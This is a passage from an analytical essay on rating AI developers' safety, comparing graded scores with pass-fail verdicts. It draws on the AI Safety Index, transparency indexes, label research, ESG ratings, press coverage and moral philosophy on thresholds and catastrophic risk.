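The average score of the six companies that appeared in every edition rose from 1.25 to 1.63, but the gains were uneven. Anthropic and OpenAI made most of their gains between the first two editions, when the number of indicators also fell from 42 to 33. Anthropic rose from 2.13 to 2.64 in that time and has hardly moved since. Meta doubled its score over the whole period, from 0.65 to 1.32, while xAI and Z.ai ended lower than they began.

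An earlier promise may explain Meta's rise. Meta published its first safety framework in February 2025, two months after its F, but it had promised one at the Seoul summit in May 2024, before the index existed. News can also change grades. Cumming reported that scores for current harms were considerably lower in winter 2025, partly because of recent incidents involving ChatGPT. Those scores reflected newly revealed harm, so they could have fallen even if OpenAI's precautions had not weakened.

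Companies' answers to the index's survey are a more direct response to being rated. Five of the eight companies answered in winter 2025, and five of the nine in summer 2026. xAI answered in winter but not in summer, so at least one of the summer respondents was new. The Future of Life Institute gives companies a little credit for taking part. Companies have used the survey to disclose facts that outsiders would struggle to find, such as what financial ties they have to the outside experts who test their models.

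### Do companies say that ratings changed their behaviour?

Public examples of either method making a developer improve are hard to find. Bommasani and colleagues point out that companies rarely explain why they change a policy, and usually have several reasons.

The best direct evidence is about disclosure. Some companies set up internal procedures to prepare their reports for the transparency index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* also found that eight of 13 companies disclosed how they protect their models from theft, and attributed some of those disclosures to the index. In the study of White House commitments, which used evidence up to the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies had published nothing on the subject. The index can't explain the full difference, because the two studies covered different companies and used different questions. Companies can also describe a security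 measure without making it stronger.

Interviews can reveal more than public statements. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Lauren Kogen of the Ranking Digital Rights Index, which rated 26 large technology and telecoms companies on privacy and freedom of expression. Kogen read internal documents from the organisation behind the index and interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. She concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies and that campaigners could use it to press for change. A similar study of AI developers could ask the employees who write safety policies whether a low grade had helped them win an argument with their managers.

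### Ratings or laws?

New laws make it even harder to attribute recent improvements to ratings. In its summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. A company legally required to publish a framework would probably do so even if nobody graded it.

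For example, the index lists Google DeepMind's new coverage of harmful manipulation as progress, but the EU's Code of Practice may have prompted that change. The Code names harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, and the transparency researchers, one of whom helped write the Code, cite Google's change as evidence that the Code is influencing what companies disclose.

Timing can sometimes show whether signing a code made companies more open or more open companies chose to sign. The Code appeared midway through the research for the 2025 transparency index, so the researchers think it had little effect on how much companies disclosed. Companies that had signed it (including xAI, which signed only part) scored 11.2 points higher on average than the others. Since the Code was so new, the gap probably arose because more open companies were more willing to sign.

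Ratings may also make developers improve by influencing laws. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the EU drew on the first edition for the AI Act's transparency requirements. If companies now publish more because of the Act, the index is partly responsible, even if no company changed anything to improve its score.

The Act also allows a better test of whether the law or the rating leads developers to disclose more. It requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, a subject on which companies had disclosed very little in all three editions, and the researchers designed some of their 2025 indicators to match the EU's template for that summary. If later scores rise on those indicators but stay flat on subjects that no law covers, such as how many people use a model, the law is more likely to be the cause. Similar gains on both would be better evidence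 that the rating has an effect.

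## Which method tells the public more?

The public learns more from a graded score than from a pass mark if both methods cover the same companies and people read the results correctly. Anyone who knows a company's score can work out whether it reaches a given pass mark. But some companies that would accept a pass-fail test may refuse an exact score, and readers may misunderstand the extra detail or never see it.

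### How much a pass mark leaves out

The overall scores in the summer 2026 AI Safety Index give a rough idea of how much information a pass mark loses. If a reader knows only the nine companies' average score, 1.27, and guesses it for each company, the average squared error is 0.64. If the reader also learns which companies reach 2.0, and the average scores of those that pass and those that fail, guessing each company's group average cuts the error to 0.09. The pass mark therefore accounts for about 85% of the variation between companies.

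| Pass mark | Companies that pass | Share of the variation conveyed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 4 | 79% |
| 2.0 | 3 | 85% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 38% |
| 3.0 | 0 | 0% |

A pass mark of 2.0 works well because it falls in the widest gap between neighbouring scores, from 1.32 to 2.01. A pass mark based on acceptable risk would fall in such a gap only by luck. Even then, a pass or fail result would not show readers the grades in separate domains, such as the low ones for existential safety.

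### Why fewer grades can bring in more companies

Many organisations measure quality exactly but publish only who passed. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) offers an explanation of why voluntary schemes do this. A mediocre company may stay out of a scheme that publishes exact scores because it doesn't want the public to know how mediocre it is. A pass would let it share the reputation of better companies.

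In the simplest version of the model, companies' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each company knows its own. A company's reward is the quality the public believes it has, minus *c* for the time and trouble of an assessment if it undergoes one. The public understands the scheme, so it assumes that an unassessed company has the average quality of all unassessed companies.

Let *c* be 0.4. With exact scores, a company of quality *q* gets *q* − 0.4 if it applies. If every company below *x* stays away, the public assumes that each of them has a quality of *x* ÷ 2. A company at *x* is indifferent when

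*x* − 0.4 = *x* ÷ 2,

which gives *x* = 0.8. Only the top fifth apply. The public learns their quality exactly, but knows only that the others lie somewhere between 0 and 0.8. A group spread evenly over a range of width *w* adds *w*³ ÷ 12 to the average variance, so the remaining uncertainty is 0.8³ ÷ 12, or about 0.043.

With a pass mark of 0.5, the public assumes a quality of 0.75 for companies that pass and 0.25 for the rest. A pass is therefore worth 0.5, which is more than it costs, so every company above the mark applies. The remaining uncertainty is 2 × 0.5³ ÷ 12, or about 0.021, half as much as with exact scores.

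A company of quality 0.6 does better by staying away under exact scoring but by applying under the pass mark. Under exact scoring, it would get 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 by applying and 0.4 by staying away. Under the pass mark, it would get 0.75 − 0.4 = 0.35 by applying and 0.25 by staying away.

The result depends on the cost. At a cost of 0.3, companies above 0.6 will accept exact scores, and the uncertainty falls to 0.018, slightly less than the pass mark's 0.021. The two methods are equally informative at about 0.315. Harbaugh and Rasmusen also consider "honors" grading, a mixture that gives middling companies a pass and the best companies exact scores.

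| Cost of assessment | Uncertainty with exact scores | Uncertainty with a pass mark of 0.5 | Uncertainty with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.0002 |
| 0.3 | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.005 |
| 0.4 | 0.043 | 0.021 | 0.011 |

At a cost of 0.4, the mixture gives a pass to companies between 0.4 and 0.8 and an exact score to those above 0.8. Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that if assessment costs anything in their model, either a plain pass mark or the mixture is always more informative than exact scores for everyone, whatever the spread of quality. But they also show that several letter grades can work best when the public expects more of some companies than of others. A company with a poor reputation may gladly pay for a B that a more admired rival wouldn't want.

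An easy pass mark can discourage good companies from announcing that they passed. Harbaugh and To (2017) point out in *False Modesty* that among companies with good news, the weakest have the most reason to boast about it, so announcing a pass can make a company look as though it only just passed. They find that companies may keep quiet if the standard is weak or the public already thinks well of them, but that all of them disclose if the standard is hard enough or graded finely enough.

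### Rating companies without their consent

Anyone can read an AI developer's published policies or test its public models without its permission. Harbaugh and Rasmusen expect finer grades in such cases, just as reviewers can rate cameras without the manufacturer's agreement. Their figures on environmental labels fit this. Of 174 voluntary labels in mostly wealthy countries, only five gave exact grades or had more than a few levels, while all five compulsory labels did. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance passed, but the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use and expected running cost.

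The argument for coarse grades mostly doesn't apply when the evidence is public. The Future of Life Institute graded four companies that didn't answer its survey.

The argument is stronger for evidence that a company can withhold, such as records of internal incidents or access to unreleased models. Even then, a pass mark beats exact scores in the example only if the burden of assessment is large, nearly a third of the difference in value to a company between the best and worst possible reputations. Filling in a survey is surely a much smaller burden than that. Opening a laboratory to auditors might be a greater one, since the company risks leaks as well as an embarrassing result. An assessor who depends on such access may learn more, and so be able to tell the public more, by promising to publish only a pass or a fail. A regulator with the power to demand access does not need to make that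 promise.

The test may also not suit a company that was rated without its help, so someone who sees only Mistral's F can't know how much of it comes from poor safety. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models like its own, because the businesses that use them decide which safety controls to add. That objection is reasonable for safeguards that customers install themselves, but it doesn't account for Mistral's lack of a published safety framework. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, also told the news agency AFP that his staff had contacted the company "many, many times" about the survey.

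### What shoppers learn from food labels

The model assumes that people draw the right conclusions from whatever the assessor publishes. Researchers have tested this thoroughly with food labels. Song, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes*, pooled 134 studies in a network meta-analysis, a method that combines studies of different pairs of labels to estimate how all the labels compare. Three of the designs resemble ways of judging AI developers:

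- Nutri-Score gives the whole product one grade from A to E, on a scale from dark green to dark orange.
- British "traffic lights" give a separate red, amber or green for fat, saturated fat, sugars and salt.
- Chilean warning labels put a black octagon on the packet for each nutrient that exceeds a limit, and for excess calories.

Nutri-Score combines several areas into one graded score. The Chilean system sets a pass mark for each area and shows only the failures.

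| Effect compared with no front label | Nutri-Score | Traffic lights | Nutrient warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of ranking products correctly by healthiness | 4.5 times | 2.9 times | 2.6 times |
| Odds of classifying a product's healthiness correctly | – | 2.2 times | 3.1 times |
| Amount of an unhealthy product that people thought advisable | 8% lower | 5% lower | 47% lower |

If half of shoppers could rank products correctly without a label, these odds would mean that 82% could with Nutri-Score, 74% with traffic lights and 72% with warnings. The gap between Nutri-Score and warnings is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between warnings and traffic lights for classifying products could be due to chance, although people found warnings the easiest label to understand.

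The evidence on what people buy is less consistent. Song and colleagues conclude that coloured labels are better at encouraging healthy purchases and that warnings are better at discouraging unhealthy ones. But compared with no label, nutrient warnings had the largest effect on healthy choices, multiplying the odds by 3.6, against 1.5 for traffic lights. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that Nutri-Score did better than warnings on the same outcome. About 95% of the studies took place in laboratories, and Song and colleagues judged more than two thirds to have a high risk of bias.

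The label designs also differ in more than their number of grades. *Impact of Five Types of Front-of-Package Nutrition Labels on Consumer Behavior*, a review of 14 studies of young adults, also found Nutri-Score the most effective format, but gave the label's colours as the likely reason, so a black-and-white version might do worse.

With those cautions, the results suggest that people use the two formats for different decisions. Grades help shoppers decide which cereal is healthier, while warnings make them think of eating less cereal.

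### When every refrigerator gets an A

A graded scale can also lose its meaning as products improve. The European Union's energy label for refrigerators, introduced in the 1990s, originally ran from A to G. Manufacturers made their appliances more efficient until the top class was crowded, so the EU added A+, A++ and finally A+++. By 2017, more than 90% of the refrigerators and washing machines sold were in those three classes. Separate efficiency rules had meanwhile forced the worst models off the market, so a new refrigerator rated A+, which most buyers would have taken for an excellent grade, was among the least efficient that a shop could sell.

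In March 2021 the EU went back to an A to G scale for refrigerators, washing machines, dishwashers and televisions. It made the new A so demanding that almost no product would earn it at first. A refrigerator that had been A+++ might now get a C, though it used as much electricity as before. If the technology is likely to improve further, EU law calls for another revision once 30% of the products sold reach class A, or half reach A or B.

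The AI Safety Index has the opposite problem in its existential safety domain, where six of the nine companies get an F. The grade doesn't distinguish a weak plan from no plan. A pass mark stops being useful sooner than a scale because it has only one boundary, and once every company is on the same side of it, readers can't use it to compare them. The assessor then has to move the boundary, as the EPA did with Energy Star, and a company may lose its pass without having changed. Publishing results under both the old and new standards for one edition would let readers see whether the company or the standard had changed.

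### Several scores for one company

People who look up a company's safety record may find several ratings that disagree. Investors have had this problem for years with ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters such as pollution, working conditions and the independence of the board. MIT Sloan reports that five agencies' ESG ratings had an average correlation of 0.61, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Credit ratings agree much more closely.

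If scores follow a bell curve, two raters whose scores have a correlation of *r* will put a random pair of companies in opposite orders with probability

arccos(*r*) ÷ π,

which is about 29% when *r* is 0.61. Pass marks wouldn't remove the disagreement. If each rater passed the companies it scored above average, the same formula shows that the two would give opposite verdicts on 29% of companies. Readers who had the scores could at least see whether a disputed company had received 51 and 49, or 90 and 10.

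Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, studied why six ESG raters disagree. Differences in measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, as when one rater judges working conditions by staff turnover and another by lawsuits. Differences in scope, meaning which subjects a rater includes, accounted for 38%. Differences in weights accounted for only 6%, so letting readers choose their own weights would resolve very little of the disagreement. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found a "rater effect", in which a rater who thinks well of a company in one area tends to score it higher in others.

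Raters of AI developers agree more on how the companies rank than on how good they are. Microsoft, for example, scored 73% in one rating and 3% in another. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter issue *AI safety report cards are out. How did the major companies do?* covered both the institute's own index and SaferAI's ratings. Readers comparing two such ratings need to know whether each assessor counted what companies promised or what they did, and neither a score nor a pass shows this on its own.

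### How journalists reported the index

Most people who hear about the AI Safety Index will see a headline about it, not the scorecard. The Future of Life Institute wants the index to make companies' practices comparable and to create "reputational pressure". The index's list of findings begins with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind staying "on top" and soon adds that inadequate safety is a global problem. When the summer 2026 edition came out in July, headline writers had to choose which finding to emphasise.

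Axios and the public radio station WKNO, in *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), chose neither and led with companies retreating from their safety pledges. Three other outlets announced that no company had done well. eWeek's headline was that no major lab had topped a C+, eNCA ran an AFP report titled *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*, and the Paraguayan newspaper La Nación published *Empresas de IA no cumplen con estándares de seguridad, advierte informe* (2026) ("AI companies do not meet safety standards, report warns").

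Two headlines mentioned Anthropic's first place, each with a qualification. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East ran *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, followed by "But No AI Firm Earns Above a C+". In *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, the journalist Krishan (2026) put "safest" in quotation marks and contrasted Anthropic's rank with reports linking its technology to the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

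These seven headlines aren't a systematic sample, but none of them simply announced a winner. Headlines about earlier editions had a similar emphasis. In December 2025, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) described the whole industry as failing, while *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI for their very low grades. In July 2025, the institute's own press release, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), combined a change in the ranking with the message that every company was falling short.

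Several of these headlines reported a graded score as a fail. The institute had set no overall minimum, so a reader of La Nación learned that companies had missed a standard but not what the standard was. The institute had itself encouraged this reading in December by describing companies' practices as "far short of emerging global standards". When grades are published without a pass mark, other people evidently supply one, usually without defining it.

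Some press coverage also misreported the ranking. The index placed Z.ai fifth and DeepSeek eighth, but AFP swapped them, although the same article correctly said that DeepSeek was behind xAI, which came seventh. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East repeated the mistake, so its readers could conclude that a company with an F had ranked above two with a D-. A list of passes and fails would have given reporters fewer details to get wrong, though any error in it would have been more serious.

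### Does first place look like a safety certificate?

Krishan's article opens by calling Anthropic the safest AI company in the world, "according to independent experts who evaluate these things". The experts had given it the highest grade of nine companies, partly for openness and governance. He soon mentions that the grade was a C+, but a reader who stopped after the first sentence would get a stronger claim than the experts made. eWeek evidently expected business readers to make a similar mistake, and warned them that the scores are "not certifications" of how safely a model performs in use.

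Companies have a reason to encourage such readings. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said that the company's emphasis on safety reassures corporate buyers that its models are less risky than its competitors'. He wasn't talking about the index. A buyer who has to pick a supplier can sensibly prefer the less risky one, but it would be a mistake to skip the checks that even the least risky supplier needs.

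None of this shows how many people confuse "safest" with "safe". Researchers could test this by showing some people the ranking, others the letter grades and others a list of passes and fails, then asking everyone which company they would choose and whether its models are safe enough. The food studies suggest that people who saw the grades would choose better, though people who saw that every company had failed might better judge whether the models are safe enough.

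### Who can use a verdict that everyone fails?

A verdict that all AI developers fail is useful only to people who have an alternative to choosing one of them. Similarly, if every cereal carries a black octagon warning label, the labels can't help a shopper choose between cereals, but they may persuade the shopper to have eggs instead.

Voters and legislators can support stricter laws, so the reviewers' judgment that companies' efforts on existential safety are "entirely inadequate" matters more to them than the difference between Anthropic's D+ and Google DeepMind's D. A business can also postpone a risky use of AI.

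A failing verdict may lose force if every company receives it in every edition, because readers can't see that the average grade has risen and may start to wonder whether the assessor would ever pass anybody. Axios reported that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. An assessor with that reputation needs to say in advance what a company would have to do to pass.

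A buyer who has decided to use one of the nine still needs the comparison, along with other information. eWeek advises purchasing teams to ask each supplier for current test results, any independent testing, plans for handling incidents and monitoring models after release, and an explanation of any major change to its safety commitments. A hospital or bank would learn more about its own risks from the answers than from a C+ or a fail, because those risks depend partly on how it plans to use the model.

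## Is there a moral line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct?

Philosophers disagree about whether there is a line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. Some think conduct is only ever better or worse. Others believe in a line but disagree about what changes when somebody crosses it. A reader who learns that every AI developer has failed may conclude that they are all behaving wrongly, but that conclusion assumes a line exists. People who believe in one can still rank the companies on the wrong side of it, so "this developer is the most responsible" and "no developer should be doing this" can both be true.

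### Only better and worse

Utilitarians judge acts by how much they improve well-being. Traditionally, they have called an act right if no available alternative would do more good, and wrong otherwise. Norcross (2006), in *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, argued that they should stop sorting acts into right and wrong. On his "scalar" view, there are no further moral facts about a set of options beyond how they rank and how much better each is than the next.

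His main example is charity. Suppose well-off people have a duty to give 10% of their income. Smith is deciding between giving 9% and 10%, and Jones between 11% and 12%, a difference of $5,000 for each. Only Smith might fall short of the duty, but the extra $5,000 from Jones would help the poor just as much. A utilitarian should therefore put as much effort into persuading Jones as into persuading Smith.

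A defender of the line might reply that crossing it matters at least a little. Norcross answers with a second case, in which the duty is now to give $10,000. Smith is wavering between $10,000 and $9,000, and Jones between $9,000 and $7,999. Only Smith might meet the duty, but persuading Jones to give the larger amount would raise one dollar more. If crossing the line mattered in itself, it should sometimes outweigh such a small difference in money. Norcross argues that no utilitarian would think it more important to persuade Smith.

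Norcross adds that any choice of line is arbitrary. Sports officials give medals to the top three but could have chosen another number. Even a natural line may not matter much. A utilitarian can call a world good if it contains more happiness than suffering, which puts the line at zero. Norcross imagines two gods, Bart and Lisa, who will each toss a coin to decide which of two worlds to create. Bart's worlds are worth +1 and −1, and Lisa's are worth +1 and +1 billion. Someone with time to persuade only one god to create the better world should persuade Lisa, even though only Bart has options on both sides of zero.

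Suppose a regulator draws a line at a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. One AI developer runs a 1.1% risk and another runs a 0.9% risk. On the scalar view, the only moral difference is that the first developer's conduct is slightly worse. Cutting either developer's risk by 0.2 percentage points would do the same amount of good.

### Demands and blame

People usually want to know what morality requires of them, not just which options are better. Norcross replies that reasons can guide a choice without requiring it, as when somebody picks cauliflower over pizza because it is healthier. He also accepts that a society might be happier if its members believed in a moral line. In *Morality by degrees* (2020), he suggests that many people find simple commands easier to follow than reasons of varying strength.

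In *Degrees and Demands*, Mason (2025) agrees that there is no sharp cut-off but thinks morality still makes demands. She compares morality, as Norcross sees it, to a doctor who explains the options and leaves the patient to choose. That is appropriate when an adult is deciding about their own life. But if the patient is an unconscious child and an operation would almost certainly save them, the doctor must operate and the parents must not interfere.

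Mason's main concern is blame. She argues that people deserve it only when they ignore a demand. Somebody who eats cornflakes when a gourmet meal is available doesn't deserve blame, because nothing required the better choice. Without demands, critics could tell a reckless AI company that it had chosen the worse option, but they couldn't properly blame it.

Norcross had considered defining a wrong act as one that it would be useful to punish, but rejected the idea because punishing an innocent scapegoat might be useful too. Mason replies that the test is whether the person deserves punishment, which depends partly on what they intended. She also thinks demands can vary in strength. A parent may say that a child "must" do homework and "must" not accept friend requests from strangers, but mean the second much more seriously. There can then be a grey area between conduct that deserves praise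 and conduct that deserves blame.

A supporter of the scalar view can still condemn a company for choosing a far worse option, and can support blaming people when blame leads them to behave better. The remaining disagreement is about whether anyone deserves blame regardless of its effects.

If blame depends on intentions and knowledge, an assessor can't judge a developer by outcomes alone. Mason discusses a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson in which a doctor can prescribe one of three drugs. The first will safely relieve the patient's symptoms. One of the other two would cure the patient and the other would kill, but the doctor doesn't know which is which. The doctor should prescribe the first drug, even though one of the others would have worked better. Similarly, a developer that releases a powerful model without testing it deserves blame even if nothing goes wrong.

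Lawlor (2009), in *The Rejection of Scalar Consequentialism*, objects to the argument from arbitrariness. He sees no problem in deriving a yes-or-no property from one that comes in degrees, and argues that Norcross can't show that every possible threshold is arbitrary. Water, for instance, gets colder by degrees but freezes at a particular temperature. So a moral line may exist, but anyone who puts it at 1% still has to explain what changes there.

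### Doing enough good

One way to keep a moral line is to require people to do enough good instead of the most good. Philosophers call this satisficing, and Michael Slote defended a version of it in the 1980s. On this view, a doctor who hears of an epidemic in a remote village may stay at home if going would risk his life, but must help if he only needs to post a box of tablets.

Hurka (2014), in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, points out that "good enough" can mean either above a fixed level or reasonably close to the best outcome the person could bring about. The second meaning resembles a relative standard, except that it compares what a developer did with what it could have done, not with what its rivals did.

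The two meanings can lead to opposite verdicts. If the fixed level is a 1% risk, a company at 0.9% passes and has no duty to improve, while one at 1.1% acts wrongly. But suppose the first company could easily have reduced its risk to 0.01%, and the second could not have gone below 1.1% without shutting down. If we judge each company by what it could have done, the second passes and the first fails. A regulator might still want to close the second company, because the public faces the same danger whether or not the company has done its best.

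In 2006 the philosopher Ben Bradley argued that satisficing permits people to make things worse for no good reason. Suppose a developer's safeguards hold its risk at 0.2%. If anything below 1% is good enough, the developer may switch off some of them and let the risk rise to 0.9%, even if this saves no money and helps nobody. A pass mark has the same defect unless the assessor also forbids developers from needlessly weakening their safeguards.

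In *Willpower Satisficing*, Chappell (2019) tries to avoid the problem by basing the minimum on effort. Roughly, people must do as much good as they can with a reasonable amount of willpower, and a theory of blame determines how much is reasonable. Leaving safeguards on takes no extra willpower, so the developer is not allowed to switch them off. But an effort-based rule might excuse a murderer who would have needed exceptional willpower to resist. It could also require less of a company whose investors push it to take risks, even though the public may need more protection from that company.

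### Rules that give way to a catastrophe

Deontologists believe that some acts are wrong even when they would lead to better results overall. A strict version of this view would forbid killing one innocent person to save a million. The legal philosopher Michael Moore took a more moderate position, called threshold deontology, in *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989), which is about whether Israel's security service could torture terrorist suspects to save lives. As *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2000) describes this position, nobody may torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but if enough lives are at stake, torture becomes permissible and perhaps even required.

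This threshold measures the harm that breaking a rule would prevent. Suppose a developer may not expose the public to serious danger unless doing so would save at least a million lives. A developer that expects its model to save 990,000 lives must then hold it back, but could release it if it expected to save 1,010,000. The escape clause in Anthropic's 2023 safety framework was similar, since it applied only in an extreme emergency.

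Alexander thinks such thresholds are arbitrary, because nobody can explain why the number should be a million and not 900,000. Moore, replying in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), summarises the complaint as a charge that thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc", added only to protect the theory from counterexamples. He had earlier compared the problem to the old puzzle of how many stones make a heap. People can recognise a heap without knowing the exact number. That is a reasonable defence of a vague line, but it doesn't help an official decide a case close to the line.

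Alexander also noticed that somebody one life short of the threshold could apparently make torture permissible by putting one more person in danger and then saving everyone. An AI developer whose rules relax when its rivals become dangerous enough could similarly speed up the race and then cite the race as its emergency.

The same difficulty arises when an act only risks killing people. One proposal is that a person may act if they think the probability of breaking a moral rule is below some threshold *t*. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, describes the objection that this seems arbitrary too, since it is unclear where *t* comes from. Small risks also add up. If *t* is 1% and ten companies each run an independent 0.5% risk of a catastrophe, every company passes, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%. A limit on each company's risk therefore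 doesn't limit the total risk unless somebody also limits the number of companies or makes the limit stricter as more enter.

### Enough protection for everyone

Some philosophers also draw a line, between having enough and not having enough, when they write about how to distribute resources. In 1987 Harry Frankfurt argued that it matters morally that each person has enough, not that everybody has the same. He imagined ten people who each need five units of a resource to survive, when only 40 units are available. If everyone got four units, all ten would die, but giving five units each to eight people would save those eight.

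This view, called sufficientarianism, is about what people have, so applied to AI it would be about how well the public is protected. Suppose again that a 1% risk marks the line. On a strict version, there is a strong reason to bring the company at 1.1% down to 1%, but no reason of the same kind to lower the risk from the one at 0.9%.

In 2007 Paula Casal separated the view into a positive claim, that it is important for people to have enough, and a negative claim, that once they do, it doesn't matter how anything more is distributed. She found the negative claim much less plausible. For example, suppose two towns are both safe enough from industrial accidents, but one faces eight times the risk of the other because a company prefers to run its experiments there. People in the riskier town could reasonably object, even though they are above the line.

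Liam Shields replied in 2012 that sufficientarians don't need the negative claim. In his version, there are still reasons to help people who have enough, but the reasons are different. For example, suppose each cut of 0.1 percentage points in a developer's risk is worth 3 while the risk is above 1%, and views differ only about what a further cut is worth once the risk reaches 1%.

| View | Value of a fall from 1.1% to 0.9% | Value of a fall from 0.9% to 0.7% |
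|---|---|---|
| Scalar view | 6 | 6 |
| Strict sufficientarianism | 3 | 0 |
| A shift at the line | 4 | 2 |

The last row assumes that each cut below 1% is worth 1. On that view, improving the worse company takes priority, but the better one still has a reason to improve. Shields's version avoids the odd result that a company can stop caring about safety once it passes. But it still needs an account of how much protection is enough and why the reasons change at that point.

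### Gentle murder

People who believe in a line also need a way to compare those who have crossed it. In 1984 the philosopher James Forrester published a puzzle that shows how this can go wrong. It uses standard deontic logic, a formal system for reasoning about what ought to happen:

1. Smith ought not to murder Jones.
2. If Smith murders Jones, he ought to murder him gently.
3. Smith does murder Jones.
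4. So Smith ought to murder Jones gently.
5. Nobody can murder gently without murdering, and in this logic, if something ought to happen, so ought anything it logically requires.
6. So Smith ought to murder Jones.

The first two statements seem true, but the conclusion contradicts the first. A common solution is to reject step 4. Suppose Smith's options, from best to worst, are no murder, a gentle murder and a brutal murder. "Smith ought not to murder" describes the best of all three, while "If he murders, he ought to do it gently" describes the best of the two that involve murder. Logicians write the second statement as O(gentle | murder), where the bar means "given". Even if Smith decides to murder, he has no unconditional duty to murder gently, because he could still refrain.

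The same reasoning applies to AI. Someone who ranks building no dangerous models first, building them with strong safeguards second, and building them with weak safeguards third can consistently call Anthropic the most responsible developer and also say it should stop building them. A league table compares only the companies that are building, so it leaves out the option of not building, which any verdict on whether to build has to include. For this reason, a reader of AI Lab Watch warned against treating relative responsibility as absolute.

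But this ranking may be wrong for an individual company. If a careful developer stops and a careless one takes its place, stopping may not produce the safest result.

### A 15% chance of catastrophe, or 30%?

In a public online argument about Anthropic in 2025, one writer saw no principle that would let Anthropic build a technology that might cause human extinction while forbidding others to do so. He thought no company should build it. Another participant asked about somebody at Anthropic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% if Anthropic is first to build AI that matches human abilities in general, and at 30% if another company is. This person might want every company to stop but think political campaigning was unlikely to achieve that.

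A third participant pointed out that Anthropic might not be first and that others might build their own systems anyway, so the difference between 15% and 30% doesn't measure the benefit of Anthropic's taking part. The person who asked the question agreed.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose a careful company has a one-in-three chance of being first, and whoever is first determines the risk. If the company stays out, the risk is 30%. If it takes part, the risk is

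(1/3 × 15%) + (2/3 × 30%) = 25%.

Taking part looks five percentage points safer. But the extra competition might make rivals hurry. If it raised the risk from a rival's system above 37.5%, the total risk would exceed 30%, and the careful company would have made things worse by taking part. Staying out might also influence others. One writer argued that if a company worth billions shut down because it feared causing extinction, many people would take the danger more seriously. If staying out created more than a one-in-six chance that everyone stopped, and stopping removed the danger, it would be the safer choice.

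The writers also disagreed about whether such calculations could settle the question. One compared building the technology to murder. If several people plan to murder Bob, he argued, that doesn't permit somebody else to try first by a method slightly less likely to succeed. The other replied that a person who refrains from murder normally leaves the victim alive, whereas a company that refrains from building may leave the public in as much danger as before. The first answered that refraining doesn't save Bob either if the other murderers carry out their plans. He added that governments could still ban the technology, and that a company that treats it as inevitable excuses itself too easily.

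A threshold deontologist could side with either of them. Five percentage points of risk to eight billion people is an expected 400 million lives, which would surely exceed any plausible threshold for breaking a rule. But much depends on whether the estimates are credible. The company that produces them has an interest in finding itself safer than its rivals, and Holden Karnofsky's account of the pressure on Anthropic's staff is a reason to want an outsider's estimate.

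Even if the figures are right, the company would only be less dangerous than its rival. It would still be running a risk 15 times as high as the 1% line used above.

### Saving one child or two

A verdict that only full compliance is acceptable can also make a partial improvement look worse than doing nothing. The philosopher Joe Horton described this "all or nothing problem" in 2017, using the example of a building about to collapse on two children. A bystander can do nothing, save one child but have both arms crushed, or save both children and suffer the same injury.

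It seems permissible for a bystander to save neither child, because saving even one would require a great sacrifice, but it seems wrong to save only one, because saving both would require no further sacrifice. It seems to follow that a bystander who won't save both ought to save neither, even though one more child would die than if the bystander saved one.

Suppose the total risk of a catastrophe would be 30% if a careful AI company stayed out of the race, 25% if it joined with half of its possible safeguards, and 20% if it joined with all of them. Joining requires the same large sacrifice whichever set of safeguards it uses. If that sacrifice excuses staying out, a pass-fail assessor would pass the company for staying out but fail it for joining with half its safeguards, because it could have used the rest at no further sacrifice. A score based on total risk would rank joining with half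 the safeguards above staying out.

Horton's own solution is that the sacrifice excuses only a bystander who isn't willing to make it. Someone willing to lose both arms to save one child has no excuse for leaving the other. Similarly, a company willing to bear the cost of joining can't use that cost to excuse leaving out safeguards that cost nothing extra.

However, the comparison with a rescuer is generous to AI companies. The bystander didn't make the building collapse and gains nothing from the rescue, while a developer creates some of the danger and hopes to profit. Horton's case fits best if a careful company mainly protects people from its rivals, but gentle murder fits better if building the technology is itself a serious wrong. The online argument was largely about which description was correct.

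### Lines that people can see

A sharp line can be useful even where harm increases gradually. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why in his work on how enemies limit wars without signing an agreement. Both sides can understand a simple rule like "no gas", but if the rule is "some gas", they may have different ideas of how much is allowed, where and in what circumstances.

Schelling made a similar point about nuclear weapons. The smallest nuclear weapons can do less damage than a large conventional attack, so the two kinds overlap in destructiveness. But governments have long treated any use of a nuclear weapon as a drastic step, and each expects the others to do the same. A country that used even one small nuclear weapon would destroy that shared expectation, leaving no equally clear place to stop.

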